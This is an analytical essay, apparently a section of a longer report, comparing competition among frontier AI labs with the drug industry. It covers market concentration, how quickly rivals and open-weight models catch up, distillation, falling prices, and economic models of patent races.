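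It has become easier to get a model from another developer, because several now publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In effect, these come with a free licence. Anderson and Sheldon (2011), in *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure*, added licensing to Sutton's theory to study genetically modified crops. In their model, licensing makes the industry less concentrated than Sutton's theory predicts, but even a very large market remains some way from perfect competition. Open-weight models probably reduce concentration in a similar way among companies that build products on top of AI. They are less help to a company that wants to compete with the best models, because it would start some months behind.

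Changes in how labs train models could divide the market further. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Engineers have to build the environments for this practice, and an environment for repairing software may teach a model little about tax law. If building these specialised environments became the main expense, a lab could lead in one field without leading in the others, as drug companies do. So far, the leading labs sell general models and compete for many of the same customers.

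Some evidence suggests that customers see the models as different products. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* examined worldwide app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and the leading assistants took few users from one another. OpenAI sought the largest possible user base for ChatGPT, while Google used Gemini to protect its existing products. Claude seems to fit the paper's third strategy, a premium one.

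But the number of people using AI was growing very fast in those years, so a product could gain users even while losing some to a rival. App-store data also leave out businesses that pay for models directly. The researchers warn that coexistence may fade as growth slows, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026). Blind comparisons also make the models look like close substitutes. In November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, the ratings on a popular leaderboard implied that people would prefer the top-ranked lab's answer to the fourth-ranked lab's only 57.7% of the time. This narrow gap suggests that many customers with ordinary questions could switch without losing much, but it doesn't rule out separate markets, because an average can hide large differences on particular tasks.

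### Why some economists and lawyers expect concentration

*AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the basic argument. Models cost a lot to develop and little to run, so the average cost falls as a company serves more people, which gives large companies an advantage over small ones. Its example is Medvi, a telehealth startup with two employees that was reportedly on track for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue. But Medvi uses AI rather than developing it, and if two people can build a business of that size with AI, it may be making other industries easier to enter.

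The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made the argument about the models themselves. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, he said the average computing cost per query "seems likely to decrease continually" as a system handles more queries. He added that users supply data that improve the product, which attracts more users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extended the argument to the whole supply chain, parts of which are highly concentrated, including chips and cloud computing. According to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market.

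*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out five criteria for a natural monopoly: how alike the products are, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects, and economies of scope, which arise when one fixed cost supports several products. General-purpose AI has economies of scope, which drugs mostly lack. The study classes data, research and computing power for training as fixed costs, and running the model as a less significant variable cost. OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit that description, since its spending on research and development was about two and a half times its cost of revenue.

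Korinek and Vipra have changed their view as the market changed. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead, they concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, although they expected strong competition among models behind the frontier. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described the market as fiercely competitive and concentration as a risk.

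Korinek and Vipra still worried, mainly because development costs were growing. Spending on computing power for training frontier systems had roughly tripled every year, so the number of labs that a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast". Under the free-entry formula, if the fixed cost F triples and market size S stays the same, a market with room for four labs has room for only two a year later. If S also triples, all four can stay. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

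They also described a feedback loop that drug companies don't have. A lab with a better model can use it to develop the next one sooner, and may pull further and further ahead. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but no lab has yet pulled away from the rest, perhaps because they all have very capable models to help them, or because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

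### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib think the industry is competitive today and will probably stay that way. Their evidence about the present is strong. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past few years. OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for its o3 model, and by August 2025 it was charging $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Two startups also overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017 because it had the key invention behind today's language models, plenty of money and huge data centers.

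User data are probably not the main source of improvement in AI models, a view Korinek and Vipra share. Reinforcement learning depends more on well-designed problems than on records of what customers typed, and OpenAI found in 2025 that training too much on users' approval made a model flatter them. The smaller role of user data weakens the comparison with social networks, where each new member makes the service more useful to the others.

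Their argument about fixed costs is much weaker. They are right that whether several firms can survive depends on the size of fixed costs relative to the market. But they compare an upfront cost of about $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025, and conclude that the fixed cost is too small to keep rivals out. A training run is only part of what a lab spends on development. OpenAI's research and development cost $19.18 billion that year, more than its revenue.

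Like the labs' other defenders, Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But a lab needs part of that spending just to keep its current customers, so that part belongs in the fixed cost.

The estimated number of labs depends heavily on the fixed cost used. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $108 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that revenue, the free-entry formula gives ten labs if the fixed cost is $1 billion, and between two and three if it is $19.18 billion. The calculation is rough because it leaves out what customers pay Google and everyone else, and because labs have raised their development spending since 2025. Still, the second result is much closer to the number of labs actually at the frontier.

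The most original part of Goldstein and Salib's case concerns fast followers, developers that match a leader's model some months later at much lower cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million two years later. The Chinese lab DeepSeek beat that rate in late 2024, when it reported training V3, a model well ahead of GPT-4, for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research. They compare AI development to a railway whose tracks cost half as much to lay every eight months. The first company could not charge monopoly prices for long, because a competitor would soon build a second line.

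Fast followers protect customers who are content with an older model, but they don't necessarily make room for more labs at the frontier. In the formula, they reduce the S available to the leaders without lowering F. The leaders can charge a premium only for capabilities the followers haven't yet matched. This could produce a market with dozens of developers and low prices, but only two or three labs willing to pay for the next advance.

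Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but fierce competition reduces their profits to 1% of revenue. Prices barely cover the cost of running the models, so each company has about $100 billion a year to develop new ones. In the free-entry model, four equal firms keep 25% of their revenue after production costs and need all of it to pay for development. Four labs could survive on 1% only if development cost very little compared with sales, or if somebody else paid for it.

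They also argue that some market power would be useful, because a lab that expects to earn nothing from a better model has no reason to develop one. They would therefore leave even a concentrated AI industry alone for now, and particularly oppose regulating its prices like a water company's. The price war example supports their point about incentives.

### The frontier at the end of 2026

The prediction that a single lab would win has not come true. The strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Goldstein and Salib named the same three in the spring, with xAI as a possible fourth, and all four led the ranking Korinek and Vipra published in November 2024.

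But the number of labs at the frontier has not grown either, even though the market has. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for all generative AI sales in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now earn revenue at about 36 times that rate. If the cost of reaching the frontier had stayed the same, the free-entry formula would predict six times as many labs there. Instead there are three or four, and each spends far more than before. Sutton's theory predicts this result when firms compete by spending more on quality. Three years is a short time to test it, though, and shortages of chips and experienced researchers may also have kept newcomers out.

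The field behind them has grown quickly. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and the number of models available rose from 22 to 453. By its count, the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Not all eight are frontier labs in the sense used here, because a developer can qualify with a cheap model of modest ability. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it.

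Despite high development costs, customers can so far still choose among three or four frontier labs and many cheaper alternatives. The number of frontier labs could still fall. If revenue growth slows before spending does, the labs will be spending as much on development as would suit a larger market.

### Mergers and ties between rivals

The number of firms can also fall when one buys another. Drug companies sometimes buy a competitor's project to end it. Suppose a company earns $100 million from an existing drug, and a small firm is developing a new one that would earn $60 million, $50 million of it from the existing drug's customers. Finishing the new drug costs $20 million, so the small firm would finish it and make $40 million. If the larger company owned both drugs, finishing the new one would add only $10 million to its income, less than the $20 million cost, so it would stop the project.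 Keeping the new drug off the market saves the larger company $50 million, so it can pay more for the project than the $40 million the small firm would make by finishing it.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that drug companies sometimes buy potential competitors' projects to shut them down. Companies were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one they already sold, especially when they faced little other competition. The paper conservatively estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions it studied were of this kind. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify competition authorities.

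Large technology companies have absorbed AI startups without formally acquiring them. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a startup with its own models, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important role in all three. The large companies seem to have wanted the researchers. Korinek and Vipra give no sign that these companies wanted to stop a rival's product, and they would have had less reason to do that because a model soon becomes outdated if it isn't updated. The deals still left fewer independent companies trying to reach the frontier.

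The merger of SpaceX and xAI in early 2026 did not reduce the number of labs, because SpaceX had no frontier model of its own. It gave xAI a parent with large revenues from rockets and satellites. Korinek and Vipra had used xAI to show that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", since it reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The merger suggests that this condition matters a lot. Google's lab also belongs to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. The free-entry formula does not account for labs like these, which can run for years without covering their costs. Independent labs have to compete with them.

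Anthropic also buys computing capacity from SpaceX, one of its competitors, which can weaken competition between them. Suppose SpaceX makes a $30 profit on every $100 of AI services it sells, and a $10 profit on the chips Anthropic rents to provide $100 of the same services. Winning a $100 customer from Anthropic then gains SpaceX only $20, because it loses the $10 from the chips. If Anthropic has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, SpaceX keeps that $10 and gains the full $30 from winning the customer, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. SpaceX could also raise its price or refuse to renew when Anthropic most needs the chips. Anthropic can protect itself by buying from several suppliers, though that is harder when capacity is as scarce as it was in late 2026.

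Such ties are common. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Google also supplies it with cloud computing. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while developing models of its own. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Goldstein and Salib are less concerned, because neither Microsoft nor any other large investor controls these startups outright, and Microsoft and OpenAI have often clashed. But a stake can change an investor's incentives even without control. When Google loses a customer to Anthropic, Google's stake in Anthropic becomes a little more valuable, so it loses less than if the customer had gone to OpenAI.

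## How long is a lead protected from imitation?

A company that launches a new drug in the United States usually has twelve to fourteen years before the first generic copy appears. A lab that launched a leading AI model in 2026 typically had two to seven months before another developer released a model about as good that anyone could download.

### Two clocks for drugs

A US patent lasts 20 years from the application date. A drug company has to apply early, in case a rival files first or someone publishes the compound. *The Relationship between Health Insurance and Pharmaceutical Innovation* notes that companies can apply as early as laboratory and animal testing. The years of human trials then count against the 20. A company that filed in the middle of the laboratory stage, about eight and a half years before approval on the timeline of Sertkaya and colleagues, would have about eleven and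 a half years of patent left at approval. US law can extend the patent by up to five years to make up for some of the lost time, but the extended patent can't run more than 14 years past approval.

Regulatory exclusivity starts on the day of approval, however long the trials took. For a new drug made by ordinary chemistry, the FDA generally won't accept an application for a copy for five years. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years, and biologics, which companies make in living cells, get twelve. Exclusivity runs at the same time as the patent, which lasts longer for most drugs, so exclusivity matters mainly when slow trials have used up most of the patent's term.

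A drug's protection from imitation ends abruptly. The FDA has found that a single generic sells for about 39% less than the original did, and that with six or more, generic prices are over 95% lower. Pharmacists can usually substitute the generic without asking the doctor, and the original commonly loses more than four-fifths of its prescriptions within a year. If a drug with $1 billion in annual sales keeps 15% of its prescriptions at the old price, its annual sales fall to $150 million. Biologics are harder to copy, and their prices fall more slowly.

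A drug patent blocks copies of one compound, but a rival can sell a different compound for the same disease long before the patent expires.

### Slow trials and missing cancer drugs

If slow trials use up patent time, companies should prefer drugs they can test quickly. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, looked for this preference in cancer research, where the length of a trial depends on how ill the patients are. The FDA typically wants evidence that a cancer drug helps people live longer. A difference in survival can appear quickly among patients with advanced cancer but may take ten years or more to appear among those with early-stage cancer, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), a summary of the study.

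Suppose a company files a patent on each of two cancer drugs three years before human trials begin.

| Years | Late-stage drug | Early-stage drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and FDA review | 5 | 13 |
| Patent left at approval | 12 | 4 |
| Patent left with the extension | 14 | 9 |

If both drugs earn the same profit per year, the early-stage drug starts earning it eight years later and earns it for nine years instead of fourteen. At the 11% return used by Sertkaya and colleagues, the eight-year wait cuts the value of the profits by 57%, and the shorter protection cuts the remaining value by another 21%. Without the extension, which Congress introduced in 1984, the shorter protection would cut the remaining value by 52%.

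Budish and colleagues name two possible causes of underinvestment, which roughly match these two cuts. Companies may care too little about distant returns, and the patent term is fixed. Some preference for early results is reasonable, since patients also benefit when a drug arrives sooner. It becomes a problem if companies discount the future more heavily than society should.

Companies put much more research into late-stage cancers, but possibly for reasons other than the length of trials. Early-stage cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients with deadlier cancers might want new drugs more. Blood cancers made it possible to test these explanations. In trials for leukemias and lymphomas, researchers routinely use the white blood cell count as a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts whether patients will live longer. A trial for a mild leukemia therefore needn't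 take longer than one for a deadly leukemia.

Budish and colleagues compared five-year survival rates in 1973 and 2003. For leukemias and lymphomas, survival improved for both the deadlier and the milder diagnoses. For other cancers, it improved mainly for the deadliest. If lower demand for treatments explained the lag in milder cancers, the milder leukemias and lymphomas should have lagged too. The researchers used the difference between the two patterns to estimate that the missing drugs would have been worth tens of billions of dollars a year to US patients.

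A biological explanation is harder to rule out. Doctors can easily take repeated blood samples from a leukemia patient, which may help them develop treatments as well as measure the results. But this advantage would explain the finding only if it helped more with mild blood cancers than with severe ones. The dollar estimate depends on the stronger assumption that survival from other cancers would have followed the blood-cancer pattern if their trials had been equally short. Survival rates for rare cancers are also imprecise because few people have these cancers.

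We can't tell from the study how much of the tilt comes from patents. Late-stage drugs are also cheaper to develop, as Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* points out, so a company might prefer them even if patents lasted forever. The study also doesn't show that cancer research as a whole is short of money. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* argues that returns on cancer drugs may have been high enough to draw research away from other diseases. It cites a count of 4,006 randomized trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all drug trials. Companies can overinvest in cancer as a whole and still neglect its early stages.

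Starting the patent clock at approval would solve only part of the problem, because companies would still have to wait for their money. A reliable surrogate endpoint shortens the trial itself, so companies earn revenue sooner and have more of the patent left after approval. Budish and colleagues considered these two remedies along with targeted subsidies, and were most hopeful about surrogate endpoints. But an unreliable surrogate endpoint could lead to the approval of a drug that doesn't help anyone live longer.

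### What protects a model

A lab protects its lead mainly through secrecy, because no law keeps comparable models off the market for a set period. It runs the model on computers it controls, so customers receive answers but never the parameters, and it publishes little about how it trained the model. Secrecy doesn't stop rivals from working out the same method independently, or researchers from taking what they know to a new employer.

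Usage terms add a little protection. Labs commonly forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models, but a customer in another country who breaks this rule may risk little more than losing the account.

The need for computing power keeps out many would-be imitators, and US export controls on chips have made it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. An earlier issue by Stewart (2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That is less than a tenth of what it costs to build and equip a one-gigawatt data center.

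Data on how customers use a model may also protect a lab, even though customers can switch easily. A closed lab sees how people use its model, while a developer whose customers download its model sees much less. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could gain a lasting advantage by training directly on live feedback from users. If that works well, Goldstein and Salib's claim that user data are no longer central to improving AI would need revising.

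### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the imitation lag for open-weight models. For each one, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of several tests and the public release of the open model's weights. The Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Earlier releases fell in a similar range, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

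By December 3, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because its score had not changed. For customers choosing between paid services, the lag had been shorter than 64 days, because Moonshot started selling access on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

Amazon has far better access to chips than Moonshot, yet its open-weight model was much further behind. Access to chips therefore can't fully explain the lag. Skill also matters, as does how much a company wants to give away.

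Other measurements give longer lags. From January 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public questions. If so, a lag measured largely on public tests understates how far behind these models are.

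In October, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

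The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks, but only one seven months older on the network attacks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. It is less confident in the network result, which rests on fewer tests, but long attacks are closer to the work customers pay a premium for.

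Labs may also have had these abilities before they released them, in which case the followers are further behind in research than in products. The product lag matters more for recovering development costs, since a lab earns nothing from customers on a model until it releases it.

Another frontier lab can end a lead sooner than any open-weight developer can. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index when Google released it to the public on October 13, about six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out. Google had been developing its own model all along, so it didn't need to copy Anthropic's.

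### Distillation

A follower that wants to copy a leading model can use distillation. It sends the model a large set of questions and tasks through the paid service that ordinary customers use, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Because the follower needs only examples of good solutions, it doesn't have to repeat the expensive experiments through which the leader discovered how to get a model to solve such problems.

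The examples can be very cheap. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At $20 per million tokens, ten million 2,000-token answers from Opus 5.5 would cost about $400,000. Long records of an AI agent at work would cost more, and the follower still has to pay for a base model and training. Even so, the answers would cost very little compared with the research that made them possible.

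How much the Chinese labs depend on distillation is in dispute. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a campaign by three US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI against distillation. Moonshot says the gains in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came from its own design work. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after the American labs tightened their defenses, and takes this as a counterexample to the view that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

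It is a good counterexample to that extreme view, but distillation may still be important. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defenses were in place, and a lab can combine its own inventions with what it learns from another model's outputs. Distillation is probably better for catching up than for taking the lead, since a model trained only to imitate another has no obvious way to overtake it.

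Whether testing before release shortens a lab's lead depends on how rivals catch up. If they rely on distillation, they need the model's outputs and can't start until the lab releases it. The lead then resembles a drug's regulatory exclusivity, which begins at approval, and earlier testing doesn't shorten it. But if rivals are approaching the same ability on their own, every month of testing uses up some of the lead, as time before approval uses up a drug's patent term.

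One case from 2026 looks more like the patent clock. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that similarly capable models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had arrived about five months later. Restricting access should have made Mythos Preview difficult to distil, yet the lag was about as long as usual. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and are describing a competitor, and GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. This is also only one case, and Z.ai may have learned from other models that were on general sale.

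The lesson from cancer research may then apply to AI too. A lab that leads by a few months has little commercial reason to fund work that will take five years if its rivals are likely to make the same discovery by then. Some safety research fits that description, such as work on reading a model's reasoning from its internal workings. But the frontier labs fund such work, so commercial protection can't be their only motive.

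### The falling price of a given capability

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of matching a score drops 66% per quarter in the early quarters after a model first reaches it, and 32% per quarter two years later. At the initial rate, an ability that costs $1 at launch costs about 12 cents six months later. A drug's price may fall as far once several generics are on sale, but that usually takes a decade or more.

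Roodman and Bye suggest that a lab can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. They caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work. Prices can also fall faster than costs if a lab sells at a loss.

Much of the fall in prices comes from the leading labs. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that this makes open-weight models less of a threat than they seem, because customers who want something cheaper can often buy it from the same lab. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

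Older open-weight models can be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Anthropic models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. But according to Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

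### How quickly the money has to come back

Recovering the $879 million average cost of developing a new drug over twelve years of protection takes about $6 million a month. A lab that spent $5 billion developing a model and had six months before a rival matched it would need about $830 million a month, more than 130 times as much. In both cases, this is the money the company must have left after paying to manufacture the drug or run the model.

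The largest labs can earn the roughly $830 million a month needed to recover $5 billion in six months. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so $830 million would be about 15% of it. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue couldn't recover $5 billion in six months even if answers cost nothing to compute.

The comparison leaves out the return investors expect while they wait for their money. Including a return of 11% a year raises the drug figure to nearly $11 million a month, because the wait is twelve years, but raises the AI figure only to about $860 million.

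The arithmetic also assumes that each model is a separate project, but labs reuse much of their work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Suppose $3 billion of the $5 billion goes into a base and methods that serve three models in a row, each with a six-month lead. Spread over 18 months, that part costs about $167 million a month. The other $2 billion, spread over six months, costs about $333 million a month, so the total falls to $500 million a month. Know-how can last longer, though some of it will reach rivals in the meantime.

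A lab still earns income after a rival catches up, because some customers stay out of habit or because they have built their software around one model. A drug company, meanwhile, can face competition from other drugs during its twelve years without a copy. The two industries therefore differ less than the length of protection suggests, but a lab still has to earn its money back much faster than a drug company does.

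### Two opposite effects of longer protection

Longer protection would make it more valuable to be first. Suppose each month alone at the front is worth an extra $1 billion to a lab, so a six-month lead is worth $6 billion and a two-year lead $24 billion. Suppose also that the lab could raise its chance of getting there first by ten percentage points by spending another $1 billion on chips. That improvement is worth $600 million if the lead lasts six months, which is less than the chips cost, and $2.4 billion if it lasts two years. The lab should therefore buy the chips only if it expects the two-year lead. Its rivals will make the same calculation, so longer protection can intensify the race.

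Longer protection reduces the pressure on a lab that has already won. To recover $5 billion, it needs about $210 million a month over two years, rather than $830 million a month over six months, so it can more easily take its time over the next model.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the competitors are. When several labs are level, none has a lead that would let it relax, and the larger prize gives each a reason to hurry. A lab that is already well ahead gains more from the extra time. Drug companies can't skip the trials the FDA requires, however large the prize, but US labs face no such rule, so longer protection for AI models could increase the temptation to hurry.

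## Does the first to market win?

A lab that releases the best model first may win early sales while its competitors have nothing as good to offer. It may also gain a lasting lead if customers stay after the others catch up. The largest prize would be a decisive lead, in which the lab's own AI speeds up its research so much that nobody can catch up. Drug companies have competed for early sales and lasting leads for decades, so their record is some guide to both. It offers almost no evidence about decisive leads, because a successful drug doesn't help its maker invent the next one the way an AI model might.

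### Patent races in theory

A patent race is an economic model in which firms spend money to be first to a discovery. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm chooses only how much to invest at the start. A larger investment gives it a better chance of making the discovery in any given month, though a lucky firm can still beat one that spent more. The winner gets the whole prize, and the others lose what they invested.

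If an investment of *x* buys a firm a discovery rate of *h* per year, its rivals' rates add up to *a*, the prize is worth *V* and the interest rate is *r*, the firm's expected profit is

*V* × *h*/(*h* + *a* + *r*) − *x*.

Faster rivals raise *a*, which lowers the firm's chance of winning. The interest rate reflects that a prize is worth less the later it arrives.

Suppose the prize is $10 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and every $4 billion invested raises the discovery rate by one per year. A firm with no rivals would invest $1.6 billion, which gives a rate of 0.4 discoveries per year, or an average wait of two and a half years.

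| Number of firms | Investment per firm ($ billion) | Total investment ($ billion) | Average wait (years) | Expected value of the prize minus all investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

A second firm triples total investment and brings the discovery forward by about 20 months, but the time saved is worth less than the extra investment. Each firm invests partly to win a prize that the other would otherwise have won, which benefits that firm but doesn't increase their combined gain. With four firms instead of two, each invests less because its chance of winning is lower, but total investment still rises. Loury found the same pattern more generally, and that too many firms enter the race.

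The table assumes the prize equals the full value of the discovery. But patients often gain more from a drug than its maker earns. In that case, one firm working alone may invest too little, and some racing would help.

*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption in Loury's model. Firms pay a running cost until one of them wins, instead of paying everything at the start. With this change, more rivals make each firm spend more. In Loury's model, a losing firm has still paid in full, so expecting to lose discourages it from investing. In Lee and Wilde's, a firm stops paying when a rival wins, so the prospect of losing discourages it much less, and it still has a reason to hurry. A lab that rents chips by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's firms, while one that has signed a take-or-pay contract for years of computing capacity is closer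 to Loury's.

Neither model lets a firm watch its rival and react. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) does, and it shows that even a tiny head start can sometimes end the race. Suppose two equally capable firms must each complete ten steps, and one is a step ahead. Whenever the second firm speeds up, the leader sees this and speeds up too. The second firm can't win, so it should give up at once rather than waste money. The leader can then slow down.

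The result depends on whether the trailing firm can leapfrog the leader. If one breakthrough can take it from step three to step seven, a one-step lead is not safe and both firms have reason to keep spending. Frontier AI looks more like this case, since the labs have often overtaken one another. These early models also leave out the possibility of a disaster that ends every firm's profits, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds.

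### Do drug companies race?

Textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested whether real drug companies race like this. Ten companies provided confidential records covering more than 17 years. The five American and five European companies together accounted for about a quarter of the world's drug research, according to Cockburn's chapter in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999). The records show spending on individual research programmes, such as one on ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug. Critics of the industry often cite these drugs as an example of waste, because at least a dozen similar ones exist.

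Cockburn compares a patent race to the Klondike gold rush. If the comparison holds, companies should increase their spending on a programme together, just as diggers all rush to the same place when they hear of gold. A company should also do worse when its rivals do well, just as every nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the rest.

Companies might also raise their spending together because they read the same scientific news. To allow for this, Cockburn and Henderson tracked the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year. They found that a company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before and, after accounting for scientific news, had little or no connection with what rivals spent.

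The prediction about nuggets failed too. Cockburn and Henderson measured productivity as important patents per research dollar. When a company's rivals were 10% more productive than average, the company was about 2% more productive than average. Rivals' discoveries seem to have helped more than they hurt, probably because companies learned from one another's results. If so, a dozen research programmes on similar drugs are less wasteful than they look. Several similar drugs may also be useful to doctors, since patients respond to them differently.

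The finding has limits, most of which Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge. Ten companies are a small sample, and the study covers only the discovery of promising compounds, whereas the largest costs come later, in human trials. The correlation would also be weak if some companies gave up after falling behind, as in the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, or if every company was already working as fast as it could and so couldn't speed up in response to rivals.

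Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI has been growing several-fold every year, but this is weak evidence that they are racing, with each responding to the other. Both companies have also seen demand rise sharply and larger models work better, and either would be a reason to spend more even without a rival. Cockburn and Henderson had data on ten companies and many programmes, and a measure of scientific news, to separate these explanations, but nobody has comparable data for AI.

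### Later drugs that started early

The record of drug approvals looks much more like a race. A drug class is a group of drugs that work in the same way, and the first one approved is called first in class. Tufts CSDD (2009) found that makers of the later drugs had rarely waited for a success and copied it, although critics call these "me-too" drugs. Since the early 1990s, 87% of later drugs had already entered human trials somewhere in the world when the first in their class won approval. Nearly a third had entered trials before the first in class did.

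A later Tufts study covered 40 drug classes in which the first drug won approval between 1998 and 2011. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that about 66% of the later drugs had reached phase 1 trials when the first drug in their class was approved, and 42% had reached phase 3. In classes whose first drug was approved between 2005 and 2011, the figures were 90% and 57%.

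The increase may be partly an illusion. Mezher's account gives the number of products on the market by 2014. If the data stop around then, a class that began in 2011 could include only later drugs approved within about three years, and these must already have been well into development when the class began. Slower followers in the recent classes would not yet have reached the market to bring the average down.

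The studies also include only drugs that reached the market, so they leave out companies that abandoned a compound when a rival pulled ahead. They show that the winners' closest competitors were already developing their own drugs, but not how many other companies had dropped out.

Because of these parallel projects, the first drug in a class is seldom alone for long. According to Tufts CSDD, the median time before a second drug arrived fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 2.5 years in the early 2000s. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016) found a median of 2.7 years across 43 classes. A drug that is protected from generic copies for twelve years or more therefore typically faces a different drug for the same purpose within three years.

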